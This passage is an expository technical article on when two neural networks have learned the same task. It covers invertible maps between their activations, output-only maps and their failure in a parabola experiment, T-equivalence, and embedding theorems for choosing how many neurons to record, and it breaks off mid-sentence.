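# Invertible Maps Between the Internal Activations of Two Neural Networks

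## The problem: same function, different activations

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs of the last layer fit a set of examples. It doesn't directly constrain the neurons in between, so two networks can give nearly the same outputs while their activations look unrelated. An invertible map between activations converts one network's activations on each input into the other's, and back again. One way to define more precisely what it means for two networks to have learned the same thing is to ask whether such a map exists, and for which inputs.

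### Two neurons, one function

The smallest useful example has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output. Both use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In network A the hidden activations are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output is $h_1 + h_2$, which equals $|x|$. In network B the hidden activations are $g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)$ and $g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x/2)$, and the output is $g_1/2 + 2g_2$, which also equals $|x|$. At $x = 3$ the activations are (3, 0) in network A and (0, 1.5) in network B. At $x = -1$ they are (0, 1) and (2, 0). Only the order and scale of the hidden neurons differ, so the map from A's activations to B's is $(h_1, h_2) \mapsto (2h_2,\, h_1/2)$, with inverse $(g_1, g_2) \mapsto (2g_2,\, g_1/2)$.

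The same trick works in a layer of any width, and Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) write it with matrices in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Rescaling multiplies the incoming weights and biases by a diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries and the outgoing weights by $D^{-1}$. Reordering does the same with a permutation matrix $P$ and its transpose $P^\top$, and it preserves the network's function whatever the nonlinearity. Rescaling relies on $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, so it fails for the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. Deng and colleagues also proved that if a sufficiently regular rule for changing a ReLU network's weights preserves the function for all starting weights, it must be a combination of reordering and positive rescaling.

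Trained networks differ in more ways than this, so matching up the neurons and reading off the scale factors is not enough to relate them. The theorem covers only changes that preserve the function for all weights, and particular networks allow others. For example, adding a neuron with zero outgoing weight adds an activation without changing the output. One can also split a neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling such features. It gives pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, even though which inputs have similar hidden activations in one network is almost unrelated to which do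 in the other.

Separately trained networks differ in even messier ways. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons in between. At most layers this lowered accuracy by a surprisingly small amount, under about 10%, but an unrestricted linear map worked clearly better, so one network's neurons were not simply reordered and rescaled copies of the other's. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), toy models that differed only in their starting weights spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. For language models, *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*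 (2026) cites a 2024 test on five separately trained copies of GPT-2 in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for recurring across models.

Separately trained networks compute only approximately the same function. The networks in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) had different training histories and the same accuracy, but they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

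*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) compares trained networks to languages that have different words for the same concept. A "fluffy Persian cat" might be a list of 512 numbers in one model and 2,048 quite different numbers in another, with a shared underlying structure. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) instead compares them to students who reach the right answer by completely different approaches. If the language comparison is right, a good translation between the networks' activations should exist. If networks are more like the students, there may be no good translation, or there may be one that still hides a difference in method.

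### The shapes that activations trace

Looking for a translation requires some vocabulary from geometry. *Transformations between deep neural networks* (Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis, 2020) uses rendered images of a model horse rotating in front of a fixed camera. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Only the horse's angle changes, so the images lie on a curve in that space. This curve is the *input manifold*, the smooth set on which the inputs lie. Its *intrinsic dimension*, $d$, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which here is one. If a lamp also moved, independently of the horse, the images would form a surface and $d$ would be two.

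We can feed the images to a network and record the activations of three of its neurons. Each image then gives a point in three-dimensional space, and this point traces a curve as the horse turns. If the curve is smooth and never crosses itself, doubles back or shrinks to a point, the three neurons give an *embedding* of the input manifold. Each point on the curve then corresponds to exactly one angle of the horse.

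Recording a single neuron may not be enough to recover the horse's angle. Suppose the neuron's activation rises until the horse is side-on and then falls. Angles just before and just after the peak give the same reading, so the reading can't distinguish them. The peak is a *fold*, which in one dimension is a turning point of a graph. Bertalan and colleagues give the example of the polynomial $p(x) = (x - 2a)x$, which folds at $x = a$. The values of two such polynomials with different $a$ are enough to recover $x$, because subtracting one from the other cancels the $x^2$ terms and leaves a multiple of $x$.

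When two networks both embed the same input manifold, each produces its own copy of it, and each point on one copy has a partner on the other. The rule that pairs them is a *diffeomorphism*, a smooth, one-to-one map with a smooth inverse. The usual picture is a rubber band with ink marks on it, since stretching the band changes the gaps between the marks but not their order. In another of the preprint's examples, the rule $S(x) = 2 + 2x + \sin(4\pi x)/(3\pi)$ maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the interval from 2 to 4. Its slope varies between 2/3 and 10/3, so the map never folds the interval, but it scales some parts up to five times as much as others.

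An *isometry* is stricter than an arbitrary diffeomorphism because it preserves every distance measured along the manifold, as when one bends a steel tape measure without stretching it. An *orthogonal map* is stricter still. It rotates the whole space, reflects it, or does both. On a line, it can only leave every point in place or flip the line about zero. A handful of matched pairs is enough to determine an orthogonal map, but an arbitrary diffeomorphism takes a great many because it can stretch differently at every point. The method of Bertalan and colleagues uses information about local stretching to reduce the problem from finding an arbitrary diffeomorphism to finding an orthogonal map.

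### Why the map has to run both ways

An exact one-way map is not evidence that two networks have anything in common. Suppose network 2 outputs 5 for every input. Replacing any network's activations with 5 then reproduces network 2's output exactly, even if that network distinguishes a thousand cases that network 2 treats the same.

Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) state in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* that the output of network 2 is a function of the output of network 1 exactly when every pair of inputs that gives equal outputs in network 1 also gives equal outputs in network 2. If this also holds with the networks swapped, each output is an invertible function of the other. Both networks can therefore discard information, as long as they discard the same information. For example, two image classifiers can correspond perfectly even if both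 ignore lighting.

This asymmetry occurs in real networks. *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* found that layers of ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, could replace layers of the shallower VGG-16, but VGG-16 layers could not replace those of ResNet-50. Testing only the first replacement would have made the layers appear to match.

Fitting a separate map in each direction doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that two linear maps between language models, one fitted each way, are not inverses of each other, and that a linear map has no inverse when the two models' activation lists differ in length. The limit on length applies to maps of the whole activation space, but real inputs reach only a thin part of it. A map restricted to that part can still have an inverse, just as a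 curve in three dimensions can correspond point for point to a curve in five. The map therefore needs to be invertible only on activations that come from the input manifold.

### "When have two networks learned the same task?"

This question comes from engineers who model physical systems. On 11 November 2019, Ioannis Kevrekidis gave a talk titled *When Have Two Networks Learned the Same Task?* (2019) at the annual meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The abstract, by Kevrekidis, Bertalan and colleagues (2019), already contains the main idea, which is to build a map between the activations of two networks from data and treat the places where the map breaks down as information about where the networks stop matching. It adds that when the outputs do not map to each other, internal activations give "a richer picture".

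The full method followed in the 2020 preprint, which reached its third version in January 2021. Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis published the peer-reviewed article, *Transformations establishing equivalence across neural networks*, in the journal *Chaos* on 1 July 2024. Its subtitle repeats the question from the talk.

Different research groups will learn different models of the same phenomenon, even from the same data, and sometimes they will have measured it with different instruments. Bertalan and colleagues want a way to tell whether such models are equivalent despite their differences. They also want to calibrate one model to another, for instance to correct a model that has the right qualitative behaviour but the wrong numbers. Cui and colleagues apply the same idea to a network and a pruned copy of it, with some weights removed to save computation.

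Maiorca describes reusing parts of independently trained models by joining them without training them together, which requires translating activations where the parts meet. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also uses translation to transfer interpretability tools between models, including probes, which read a property off a model's activations, and steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to them. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moving a steering vector from model A to model B uses the map from A to B, but moving a probe built on A uses the map from B to A, because B's activations must be translated into A's before the probe is applied. Transferring both tools therefore requires maps in both directions, though they need not be exact inverses.

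### Three versions of the problem, two sets of points

Bertalan and colleagues pose the problem in three versions. The output-only version asks for an invertible map from the outputs of one network to the outputs of the other. It requires the least access and suits cases where another group will share only its predictions, but a network often has few outputs, and they may fold the input manifold. The internal-neuron version asks for a map between selected neurons inside each network. If the selected neurons embed the input manifold, they determine the activation of every other neuron in their network, so a map between these two small sets of neurons in principle gives a map between all the activations of both networks.

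The remaining version lets the inputs differ, as long as they correspond. Two cameras watch the same horse, one from above and one from below, and each network receives only its own camera's images. The map must match the activations for a view from above with those for the view from below at the same angle. The preprint's formal definition assumes that the correspondence between the two input sets is an isometry, but its experiments also handle uneven stretching, given consistent information about small neighbourhoods on both sides. *Transformation Equivalence of Neural Networks* (Kobayashi, 2026) studies a related notion, in which two networks yield the same results through a transformation of input and output. Kobayashi gives procedures for constructing such pairs, whereas Bertalan and colleagues start from two finished networks and look for the transformation.

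In every version, researchers choose what to observe, build the map, test it, and only then interpret it. Early mistakes are hard to correct later. For example, if two inputs give the same observations in one network but different observations in the other, even careful fitting cannot produce an invertible map.

Testing in particular depends on distinguishing two sets of inputs. The *network training set* is the inputs used to train the two networks. The *map-fitting set* is the inputs whose activations are used to build the map. It can cover a much wider range because it needs no correct answers, and one can run a trained network on any input and record its activations. In the example with the stretched line, one network was trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and the other on inputs between 2 and 4, while the map was built from inputs between 0 and 4, much of that range far outside each network's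 training range.

A map that works over that whole range shows that the two networks' activations correspond there, though both networks may still extrapolate badly. Testing whether the map itself extrapolates requires inputs in neither set, because the points in this range helped to build it. The choice of map-fitting set also strongly affects the result. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fitted linear maps to transfer interpretability tools between language models. Maps fitted on ordinary questions transferred the tools only partly, and adding unlabelled prompts of the kind a tool operates on recovered most or all of the rest.

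## Mapping outputs only, and where it fails

The output-only version of the problem is the simplest to state. Write $N_1(x)$ and $N_2(x)$ for the two networks' outputs on an input $x$, each a list of $m$ numbers, and let $D$ be a finite sample of inputs from the input manifold $\mathcal{M}$. Bertalan and colleagues define the *output-only map* as an invertible map $T$, from lists of $m$ numbers to lists of $m$ numbers, that satisfies

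$$T(N_1(x)) = N_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D.$$

The equation is too easy to satisfy if it only has to hold on sampled inputs. If no two of them give the same output in either network, a lookup table that pairs up the outputs is exact and invertible, but it can't be used for new inputs. The equation is a meaningful constraint only if it must hold on all of $\mathcal{M}$, or if $T$ is smooth enough for a dense sample to determine it.

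### When an output-only map exists

Cui and colleagues' criterion, that the two networks must give equal outputs on the same pairs of inputs, takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose $T$ exists on all of $\mathcal{M}$. If $N_1(x) = N_1(y)$, applying $T$ to both sides gives $N_2(x) = N_2(y)$. Applying $T^{-1}$ gives the converse, so

$$N_1(x) = N_1(y) \iff N_2(x) = N_2(y).$$

Suppose instead that this condition holds. We can then define $T$ at any output $u$ of network 1 by picking an input $x$ with $N_1(x) = u$ and setting $T(u) = N_2(x)$. The choice of $x$ doesn't matter, because all inputs that give $u$ in network 1 give the same output in network 2. $T$ also maps different values of $u$ to different outputs, so it has an inverse.

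Each network groups inputs that share an output, and $T$ exists exactly when both networks form the same groups, whatever values they assign to them. For example, on the interval $[-1, 1]$, the functions $x^2$ and $5 - |x|$ both group each $x$ with only $-x$, so $T(u) = 5 - \sqrt{u}$ converts the first into the second.

A one-way map needs only half of the condition. In *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, one representation "covers" another if some map takes the first to the second. When network 1 merges no inputs, this map is $T = N_2 \circ N_1^{-1}$, which recovers the input from network 1's output and then runs network 2 on it. This works whatever network 2 computes, so only the form of the map is informative.

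The assumptions so far allow $T$ to be discontinuous. It is continuous if both networks are continuous, as networks of tanh or ReLU neurons are, and $\mathcal{M}$ is compact, which for a set in ordinary space means that it is bounded and contains its own edges. Suppose instead that some outputs $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ of network 1 approach an output $u$, but the values $T(u_k)$ don't approach $T(u)$. Then infinitely many of these values stay at least some fixed distance from $T(u)$. Keep only those terms, and let $x_k$ be an input that produces $u_k$. Since $\mathcal{M}$ is compact, some subsequence of these inputs converges to an input $x$ in $\mathcal{M}$. Since $N_1$ is continuous, $N_1(x) = u$, and so $T(u) = N_2(x)$. Since $N_2$ is continuous, the values $T(u_k) = N_2(x_k)$ approach $N_2(x) = T(u)$ along the subsequence, which is a contradiction. Swapping the networks shows that $T^{-1}$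 is continuous too.

If the set of inputs isn't compact, $T$ can exist but be discontinuous. Let the inputs be angles from 0 up to, but not including, $2\pi$, with $N_1(x) = (\cos x, \sin x)$ and $N_2(x) = (x, 0)$. Neither network merges any inputs, so $T$ exists, but it is discontinuous at $(1, 0)$, where its values jump from near $(0, 0)$ on one side to near $(2\pi, 0)$ on the other. Adding the endpoint $2\pi$ makes the set of inputs compact, but network 1 then merges 0 with $2\pi$ and network 2 doesn't, so $T$ no longer exists.

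Even when $T$ is continuous, it may not be smooth, so the merging condition alone doesn't guarantee a diffeomorphism. If $N_1(x) = x^3$ and $N_2(x) = x$, then $T$ is the cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero, so it turns a tiny error in network 1's output near zero into a much larger one.

If each network has a single output, a continuous invertible map $T$ between the outputs must be strictly monotone, meaning always rising or always falling. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) uses this fact to adjust a classifier's confidence without changing its ranking of the classes. If the inputs also form an interval, then $N_2 = T(N_1)$ must switch between rising and falling at exactly the same inputs as $N_1$. A turning point that appears in only one of the networks therefore rules out such a map.

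### On the training set, the map is close to the identity

Suppose both networks have learned the same task $f$ well. For an output $u = N_1(x)$ on the network training set,

$$|T(u) - u| = |N_2(x) - N_1(x)| \le |N_2(x) - f(x)| + |f(x) - N_1(x)|.$$

So $T$ differs from the identity map by at most the sum of the two networks' errors. We learn from such a map only that both networks fit the data, which we already knew from their training errors.

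It doesn't even guarantee an exact inverse. Where $f$ is nearly flat, a ripple far too small to affect the error can make one network's output reverse direction where the other's doesn't. A sensible analysis therefore has to ignore folds at the scale of the fitting error.

Mapping only the outputs is more useful on the training set when the two networks have different tasks, as in calibrating one model to another. When the tasks are the same, the map is interesting mainly on inputs outside the training set, where nothing forces the networks to agree.

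### The parabola experiment

Bertalan and colleagues show this with a very simple example. The target function is $f(x) = -x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, but both networks train only on inputs from the left half, $[-1, 0]$, where the curve rises from $-1$ to 0. The training set has 10,240 examples. Network 1 has one input, one hidden tanh neuron and one output (1-1-1). Network 2 has three hidden layers of eight tanh neurons each (1-8-8-8-1).

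Both networks fit the left half closely, with training errors of about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Their validation errors were 0.14 and 0.10, thousands of times larger. This suggests that the validation inputs included the right half, because a network that fit the left half perfectly and output 0 everywhere on the right would have a mean squared error of exactly 0.1 over the whole interval.

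The two networks behave differently on the right half. Network 1 has a single hidden neuron, which computes $\tanh(wx + b)$ for some weight $w$ and bias $b$. This function is strictly monotone, and the output layer can only stretch, shift or flip it. Since training made the output rise on the left, it must keep rising on the right, though ever more slowly. Network 2 has enough neurons for its output to change direction, and on the right half it folds back.

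We can easily check the consequence by hand if we replace the two trained networks with formulas of roughly the right shape. For network 1 we use $0.87\tanh(2x + 1.8) - 0.82$, which stays within about 0.01 of the parabola $-x^2$ on the left half. For network 2 we use the parabola itself.

| Input $x$ | Stand-in for network 1 | Stand-in for network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.99 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
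| 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −1 |

A map from network 1's output to network 2's works over the whole interval, because each output of network 1 comes from only one input and so determines network 2's output. For example, −0.24 and 0.04 both map to −0.25. This map has no inverse, because −0.25 would have to map to −0.24 when the input was −0.5 and to 0.04 when it was 0.5. More data won't help, and a least-squares fit would predict about −0.10, midway between the two values, which is wrong for both inputs.

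A real sample will seldom contain two inputs that collide exactly, so the failure usually shows up as an extremely steep map. Between $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.49$, the outputs of the network 2 stand-in differ by about 0.01 and those of the network 1 stand-in by about 0.29, so a map from network 2 back to network 1 would need a slope of nearly 30 between those two points. The required slope grows without bound as the second input approaches 0.5. Before fitting a map, one should look for pairs of inputs like this, whose outputs are close together in one network and far apart in the other.

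In the stand-in version, the map fails even though network 2 is correct everywhere. It fails where the two networks stop merging the same inputs, which may not be where either network becomes inaccurate.

Bertalan and colleagues plotted the trained networks' outputs against each other and found that the map was invertible over the training data and a small region beyond it. The stand-ins have no such margin, because the parabola peaks at exactly 0, the edge of the training range. A trained network needn't peak exactly there. If network 2's output is still rising slightly at $x = 0$, it peaks at some small positive $p$. Both outputs rise from $-1$ to $p$, so an invertible map exists on that range. To the right of $p$, network 2's output falls back through values it has already taken. If it keeps falling until $x = 1$, a separate invertible map exists on $[p, 1]$, but joining the two maps would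 pair some outputs of network 2 with two different outputs of network 1. Cui and colleagues later repeated this experiment to certify how far the map stays invertible.

### Hidden layers can keep apart what outputs merge

Bertalan and colleagues then replaced the outputs with activations from each network's last hidden layer (one neuron in network 1 and eight in network 2). They used 512 neighbourhoods of 1,024 points each to compute one coordinate for each network that tracks position along the input interval. The two coordinates agreed up to a possible change of sign. This gave a map over all of $[-1, 1]$, including where the output-only map had failed, and they used it to reconstruct network 2's hidden activations from network 1's single neuron.

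The repair involves only network 2. Its output layer combines eight activations into one number, and different sets of activations can have the same weighted sum. For example, two of the neurons might give (0.9, −0.4) at $x = -0.5$ and (0.1, 0.4) at $x = 0.5$, and both pairs add up to 0.5. The two inputs therefore still produce different activations in network 2's last hidden layer, and only the output layer maps them to the same number.

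The switch doesn't help Network 1, since its output was already one-to-one with the input. One neuron happens to be enough for this very simple network because $\tanh(wx + b)$ never takes the same value twice when $w$ isn't zero, but the general guarantee for inputs on a curve requires three neurons.

Looking inside a network doesn't always help. Each layer is a function of the one before it, so if a layer gives two inputs identical activations, all later layers do too. Bertalan and colleagues warn that a layer with too few neurons, or one whose neurons have become constant, can fold or collapse the input manifold. Any usable neurons must then come from earlier layers.

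### What this means for classifiers

Classifiers are a hard case for output-only maps because they give many inputs the same output. If two networks each sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes and output only the label, an exact invertible map between them can only rename the labels. Suppose the networks agree on most images, but network 1 groups one image with the 3s and network 2 groups it with the 5s. Then no exact map exists in either direction. Separately trained classifiers usually disagree on some images, so there is usually no exact map between them, and an approximate one shows little more than how often their labels agree.

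Reporting probabilities helps somewhat. If network 2 is just more confident than network 1, with every score doubled before the scores become probabilities, an invertible map between the two lists of probabilities exists. But ten probabilities that sum to one contain only nine free numbers. If the images vary in twelve independent ways, such as slant, stroke width and position, then a typical image belongs to a family of images, with at least three dimensions, that all receive the same probabilities. An invertible map requires the second classifier's probabilities to be constant along exactly the same families. These families are whole surfaces of inputs, rather than the isolated pairs that shared an output in the parabola experiment, and nothing in training the two classifiers separately makes them match.

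These merged inputs can look very different to a person. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) describes a network that produces identical features for an image of a "3" and two altered versions that look like a "6" and a "4". If a second network produces different features for any two of these images, no invertible map can match the two networks' features on a set of inputs that contains both. This problem may never arise for a map built only from ordinary digits.

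### T-equivalence: exact agreement after changing inputs and outputs

An output-only map feeds both networks the same input. Kobayashi studies a looser relation, *T-equivalence*, which also allows a change of input. Two networks $F_1$ and $F_2$ are T-equivalent if there are invertible maps $\phi$ on inputs and $\psi$ on outputs such that

$$F_1(x) = \psi(F_2(\phi(x))) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

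If $\phi$ is the identity, $\psi$ is an output-only map. If $\psi$ is also the identity, the networks compute the same function. The relation is symmetric and transitive, so it divides networks into equivalence classes.

Kobayashi constructs such pairs from the weights. In the simplest case a network with one hidden layer and one output computes $F(x) = \tanh(v \cdot \tanh(Ux))$, where $U$ holds the weights into the hidden layer and $v$ the weights out of it. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and two signs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, each either 1 or −1. A second network has weights $\rho_1 U A^{-1}$ and $\rho_2 v$. Give it the input $Ax$, and the matrices cancel. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the signs move to the front:

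$$\tanh\big(\rho_2 v \cdot \tanh(\rho_1 U A^{-1} A x)\big) = \rho_1 \rho_2\, F(x).$$

A network that takes lengths in feet can therefore exactly reproduce the outputs of one that takes them in metres, if we also rescale its first-layer weights by the conversion factor. Changing only the sign of $U$ negates the network's output for every input. In all these pairs, the hidden activations also match, up to a common sign.

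The idea is most useful for networks that compute with quaternions, which are four-component numbers whose product depends on the order of multiplication. These networks have a left and a right version, depending on which side the weights multiply from. Simulations had long suggested that the two versions are equally powerful, and an explicit transformation between them confirmed this.

Allowing $\phi$ to move the inputs makes it possible to map between some pairs of networks that have no output-only map. On the whole real line, $-x^2$ has the same value at $-1$ and 1 but $-(x - 0.3)^2$ doesn't, so no function of the output converts the first into the second. Shifting the input by 0.3 makes them equal. Moving the inputs doesn't help in the parabola experiment, because an invertible $\phi$ can change which inputs share an output but not how many do, and on $[-1, 1]$ network 1 never repeats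 an output while network 2 does.

T-equivalence differs from a fitted map mainly in the evidence behind it. Kobayashi's transformations are derived algebraically and hold exactly for every input, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. The list of constructions is also incomplete, so failing to find a transformation doesn't prove that two networks are inequivalent. A fitted map can relate a much wider range of networks, but it is approximate and depends on the sampled inputs.

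Kobayashi also notes that the definition requires $\phi$ and $\psi$ "only to be invertible" and that a stricter requirement might be better. It probably would be, because the current one allows $\phi$ to be discontinuous. With two or more input variables, nearly every output value comes from infinitely many inputs, and a discontinuous $\phi$ could pair those inputs in any way, which would make almost any two networks equivalent. The lookup table on a finite sample has the same defect. Both definitions need to require continuity or smoothness for a successful map to be good evidence that two networks are similar.

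## Choosing which internal neurons to use

In the parabola experiment, an invertible map could be built from hidden activations but not from outputs. To build one for other pairs of networks, we need to know how many neurons to record and which ones.

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the input manifold and $d$ its intrinsic dimension. Choose $\ell$ neurons from each network, with $\ell \ge 2d+1$, and write $H_1(x)$ and $H_2(x)$ for the two lists of activations on an input $x$. Bertalan and colleagues define the *internal-neuron map* as an invertible map $T$ that satisfies

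$$T(H_1(x)) = H_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D,$$

where $D$ is again a finite sample from $\mathcal{M}$.

$T$ is written as a map from the whole $\ell$-dimensional space to itself, but it only has to be invertible on $H_1(\mathcal{M})$, the set of activations that inputs on the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ produce. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ both embed $\mathcal{M}$, then $T = H_2 \circ H_1^{-1}$ is a diffeomorphism from $H_1(\mathcal{M})$ to $H_2(\mathcal{M})$, whatever tasks the networks learned. So we only need to check, separately for each network, whether the chosen neurons embed $\mathcal{M}$.

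A network can behave erratically on activations outside the image. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network that predicts the next frame of a simulation of a car driving around a valley. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly over the hill. Moving the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the frame, and some lines hit another part of the curve, which made the car jump to the corresponding position.

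### Why 2d + 1 neurons are enough

The number $2d+1$ comes from a theorem Hassler Whitney proved in 1936. The theorem, as stated in *Attractor Reconstruction I* (Sauer, 2006), is that the embeddings of a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold form an open and dense set among all its smooth maps into $2d+1$ dimensions. "Open" means that a small enough change to an embedding leaves it an embedding. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can turn any smooth map into an embedding.

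This doesn't yet mean that a randomly chosen map is likely to work, because an open and dense set can have low probability. For example, we can put an open interval around every fraction between 0 and 1 and make the lengths add up to 0.01. Together, these intervals form an open and dense set, but a random number between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of landing in it.

Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli (1991), in *Embedology*, closed this gap by showing that almost every smooth map into $n$ dimensions embeds the manifold if $n > 2d$. "Almost every" means that adding a random linear map to any smooth map gives an embedding with probability one. Their theorem also guarantees a one-to-one map for compact sets that aren't manifolds, such as fractals. For these sets, $d$ is the box-counting dimension, which means that covering the set takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$.

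Sauer sketches the proof by counting boxes. Covering the set takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes of size $\varepsilon$, which form about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ pairs. After we add a random linear map, the images of two given boxes overlap with probability about $\varepsilon^n$, because they must agree to within about $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ coordinates. The probability that at least one pair overlaps is therefore at most about $\varepsilon^{n-2d}$. If $n > 2d$, this goes to zero as the boxes shrink.

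The count applies to boxes that are some distance apart. A map can also fail at a single point by flattening the manifold in some direction, just as a parabola's slope is zero at its peak. Specifying a point and a direction there takes $d + (d-1) = 2d-1$ numbers, and the map flattens that direction only if $n$ derivatives vanish at once. A typical map therefore avoids flattening once $n \ge 2d$, and the last coordinate is needed only to prevent crossings between distant points.

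We can use fewer neurons if we tolerate a few exceptions. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018) proved in *A probabilistic Takens theorem* that more than $d$ coordinates are typically enough to separate all points outside a set of probability zero, so $d+1$ neurons could replace $2d+1$. But even if no sampled input lies exactly on a crossing, different inputs near it still give almost identical activations, so a map fitted to real data can be badly wrong there.

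These theorems are about typical maps, and a particular trained network may not be typical. Bertalan and colleagues assume that its neurons behave like typical functions on the input manifold. This is a reasonable starting point, but the network's structure can make it false. For example, if the first step of a network squares its input, every later neuron gives $x$ and $-x$ the same activation, so no set of these neurons can embed an interval around zero. We can therefore use the theorem to decide how many neurons to try, but we still have to check that they give an embedding.

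### The quadratic example

Bertalan and colleagues use the folding polynomials from earlier, $p_a(x) = (x-2a)x$, to illustrate the count on the interval $[-1, 1]$, with $a$ chosen at random between $-1$ and 1. Setting $p_a(x) = p_a(y)$ and factorizing gives

$$(x-y)(x+y-2a) = 0,$$

so two different inputs share a value exactly when $x + y = 2a$, that is, when they lie at equal distances on either side of $a$. One such polynomial always folds the interval.

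Now add a second polynomial $p_b$ with $b \ne a$. Two inputs that share both values would need $x+y$ to equal both $2a$ and $2b$, which is impossible. Subtracting one polynomial from the other recovers the input, as before:

$$x = \frac{p_a(x) - p_b(x)}{2(b-a)}.$$

The slopes $2(x-a)$ and $2(x-b)$ are also never both zero, so these two polynomials embed the interval, although the theorem uses three. If $a$ could lie outside $[-1,1]$, one polynomial would be enough, since it would be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing on the interval. So $2d+1$ neurons are sufficient in the typical case, but aren't always necessary.

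The theorem can't guarantee success with two functions because other pairs fail. For example, $x^2$ and $x^3 - x/4$ equal $1/4$ and 0, respectively, at both $x = 1/2$ and $x = -1/2$, so the curve they trace in the plane crosses itself. Slightly changing the two functions moves the crossing but doesn't remove it. Adding a third function that takes different values at the two inputs removes the crossing by lifting one strand of the curve above the other.

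Embedding a $d$-dimensional manifold takes at least $d$ neurons, and sometimes more. For example, a closed loop has $d = 1$, but a single neuron can't embed it, because the neuron's activation must return to its starting value around the loop and so repeats values along the way.

### Rules for picking neurons and layers

Because any fold remains in later layers, Bertalan and colleagues take neurons only from layers where every earlier layer has at least $2d+1$ neurons. Any layer or set of neurons they select must also contain at least $2d+1$ neurons, though the set can span several layers. In one of their experiments, the inputs come from a square, so $d = 2$, and the networks have four hidden layers of five neurons each, which is exactly $2d+1$. The networks have only two inputs, but this causes no fold because the square lies unfolded in the input space. The two-neuron output layer is too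 narrow for the guarantee.

A network can break this rule without folding its inputs, as the first network in the parabola experiment did with its single hidden neuron. Skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged, make a narrow layer less of a problem because later layers can receive information that the narrow layer loses.

The next step is to discard neurons that add no information. A neuron whose activation is constant over the map-fitting set can't separate any inputs. Two copies of the same neuron count as one, even if one is rescaled or passed through a one-to-one function. For example, $h$ and $\tanh(h)$ separate the same inputs. Rescaled copies have a correlation near 1 or $-1$. A scatter plot of two neurons' activations also shows curved relationships.

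We can then test whether the remaining neurons collapse the manifold to a lower dimension anywhere. We pass a small neighbourhood of inputs around a point through the network and compute the $\ell \times \ell$ covariance matrix of the selected activations. If the neurons embed the manifold there, the activations form a nearly flat $d$-dimensional patch, so $d$ eigenvalues are clearly larger than the others. If fewer than $d$ are, the neurons have collapsed at least one direction of the manifold. In the experiments of Bertalan and colleagues, three neurons on a one-dimensional manifold gave $3 \times 3$ matrices of rank 1, and five neurons on the square gave $5 \times 5$ matrices of rank 2.

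With neighbourhoods of nonzero size, the rank depends on a threshold. For example, suppose the inputs to a single quadratic $p_a$ are spread evenly within 0.05 of some point. The variance of $p_a$ is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ if that point is $a$, where the graph is flat, and about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, or 1,500 times larger, if it is 0.5 away from $a$. The rank at the fold approaches 0 as the neighbourhood shrinks, but the computed variance is never exactly zero, so one has to compare eigenvalues across the manifold.

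The rank test doesn't detect crossings. The curve traced by $x^2$ and $x^3 - x/4$ has rank 1 everywhere, since its two slopes are never both zero, but it sends $1/2$ and $-1/2$ to the same point. One should also search the sample for inputs that are far apart but give nearly equal activations.

### Curvature and conditioning

Neurons that pass all these checks can still make a poor basis for a map. Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing Embedology*, point out that an embedding may send nearby points far apart and distant points close together, so that a little noise in the coordinates causes a large error in the recovered point. They study repeated measurements of a dynamical system and ask for a *stable* embedding, which keeps distances within fixed limits. In the notation used here, the condition is

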